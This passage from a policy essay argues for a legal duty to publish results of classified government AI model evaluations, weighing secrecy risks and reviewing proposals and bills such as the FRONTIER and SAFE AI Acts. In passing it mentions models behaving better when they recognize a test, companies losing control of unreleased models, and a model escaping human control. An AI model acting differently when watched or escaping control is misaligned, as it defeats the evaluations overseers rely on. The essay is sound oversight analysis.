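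A foreign intelligence service could train a model on leaked and stolen American documents until it learned how officials usually write about secret programs. Documents that the government released twice, with fewer redactions the second time, would be especially useful, because the service could check the model's guesses against the newly revealed text. The Kennedy files contain many such pairs, though they are old. Most guesses might be wrong, but a few analysts could check the promising ones, and the model would let them cover far more documents than people could read unaided. Klein was writing in 2024, and today's models are much better at this kind of work. Because an agency can't take back a released document, it also has to worry about future models.

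The risk that a model will infer secrets is greatest for redacted originals. A short entry written for publication, in standard categories and with no redactions, gives a model much less to infer them from. Klein reasonably expects the public to trust summaries less than originals, which is the main reason to have an inspector compare the entries with the log. Agencies could also follow Klein's advice for any release and have their own models try to infer the secrets before publication. Language models can speed up review too. By 2024, the State Department's tool had reviewed more than 450,000 diplomatic cables.

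Some risk would remain. Nine entries a year would add up to 45 after five years, and a rival could use them to trace how the project's abilities were growing. Officials who want to withhold an entry for this reason should have to tell the panel, in private, which secret a reader could infer from it and what other information the reader would use. If they can't, their argument is too vague to justify withholding it.

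### Other objections to publishing

Publishing a result can reveal American progress. If officials reported that a secret model had crossed a threshold for hacking, China might speed up its own work or try harder to steal the model. Where the secret model is a version of a commercial one, the report would add little to what anyone could learn by testing the public version. The objection is much stronger when the project's existence is secret. Congress could let officials combine the results of all classified AI projects without naming the agencies, but with only two or three projects this would hide little. The panel might then have to let officials delay publication by a year or more. If the yearly totals still included the event, readers would at least know that an entry was missing.

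Testers might also write less candidly if they expected publication. The concern is reasonable, since some FBI employees worried that audits and penalties were discouraging colleagues from useful searches. But the nuclear safety board's staff have written blunt public reports for years. Congress protected the Energy Department's internal deliberations from publication, and it could do the same for the testers' drafts and emails.

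Worse, officials might avoid any test likely to produce a reportable result if the law required them to publish findings but not to test. Congress would therefore have to require a minimum set of tests before anyone used a system, and make officials disclose any they skipped.

Publication could also falsely reassure people. In the invented year, 34 of the 40 evaluations stayed below the threshold, which a spokesperson could present as an 85% safety record. That number would mean very little, because one bad result can outweigh 34 good ones and a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. The FBI's 98.6% compliance rate was similarly misleading, because it left out searches that agents made with a particular filter. The yearly report should therefore list what the testers didn't examine. Secrecy can also falsely reassure people, if they take the absence of news to mean that nothing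 has happened.

Finally, a developer could try to avoid the duty by never disclosing a model. The America First Policy Institute argues that the June executive order allows this, because developers give the government access only to models they plan to release to others. Companies can use stronger models internally for months. The institute would require disclosure of any system, at any stage of development, that matches or beats the company's best on the government's classified benchmarks. A company could not then avoid disclosure by altering a model slightly or saying it never meant to release that version.

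The same rule would suit a secret government project, which may never release anything. But someone has to run the benchmarks on the hidden model, and a company that wanted to hide the model could delay running them. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They asked for mandatory independent evaluations before a model is used internally, as well as before it is released.

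### Current proposals

Just Security's *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, written while the Biden administration was drafting its 2024 memorandum, comes closest to the duty described here. It calls for mandatory declassification reviews of AI system inventories, assessments of the systems' effects, studies of how well they work, and the legal opinions behind them. Agencies would have to carry out these reviews without waiting for a request. If redactions would make a document unintelligible, the agency would publish an unclassified summary. Agencies would also publish yearly statistics on systems that affect the rights or safety of people in the United States.

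The article models its proposal on the surveillance opinions and correctly notes that the public has learned a great deal from them. But it borrows their standard of disclosure "to the greatest extent practicable", which has not made officials publish the March 2026 ruling. It proposed that the president impose the duty by memorandum, which a later president could have canceled, as Trump canceled Biden's memorandum in June 2026. Its main concern is the treatment of people on watchlists or under surveillance, so the reviews might not clearly cover a test in which a model escaped human control.

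The Federation of American Scientists wants to improve the evaluation process under Executive Order 14409 without making the results public. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check the evaluations, while cleared agencies would keep the final decision. NIST, the federal standards institute, would publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models. Another layer of review would take time and money, but the centers already have secure buildings and suitable staff.

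The proposal stresses that these centers don't depend on AI developers for money, so they have no stake in whether a model gets the "covered" label. But the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes them as reliant on federal support and on a long-term relationship with the agency that sponsors them. The centers would probably catch technical mistakes, and the NSA might well listen to them because it knows them, but they would be less likely to embarrass a sponsor in public. Neither of the federation's main recommendations requires anyone to publish a model's results.

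Others would leave oversight to people with clearances. The America First Policy Institute suggests, as one option, that the top companies report regularly, perhaps monthly, to the NSA, the Treasury and the government's testing center. The reports would include benchmark scores, the computing power used for undisclosed models, and weaknesses in the models and the systems they run on. The proposal includes no public reports, though the institute doesn't argue against them.

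There is a good case for reporting only to cleared officials, who can use the full details to protect networks. The public would get a thinner account and could do less with it. A closed report also avoids most of the risk of helping attackers, and companies may be more candid in one. Much of what the institute wants reported is too sensitive to publish anyway. But closed oversight can fail without anyone outside noticing. The Energy Department denied information to its nuclear safety board eight times in the first half of 2026, and the public found out because the board publishes. If the NSA ignored a cleared panel's warning about an AI model, the panel could not tell anyone outside the classified system. A public duty would work best alongside the closed reports, with the cleared readers confirming that the public entries were complete.

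Congress has several newer bills to work with. A bill from September 2025 would have the Energy Department run standardized AI evaluations, some of them classified. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a sponsor promised that it would give the public necessary information. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills that were on the table in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

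- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.
- Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model, and would rely on independent organizations to check models.
- Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organizations but sets no binding federal safety standards.

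The FRONTIER Act has the clearest publication rules. Large developers would have to publish a redacted copy of their yearly audit, according to a July summary of an earlier version of the bill (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), which Trahan has since revised. Any developer of a frontier model would also have to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks by the time it was deployed. Companies could redact these reports for national security and other reasons. They would send incident reports to the regulator.

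These rules apply to companies, and Hashim and colleagues don't mention anything in the three bills that would require the government to publish its own test results. The SAFE AI Act would be the natural place to add that requirement, since its evaluators would be government employees who see models before anyone uses them.
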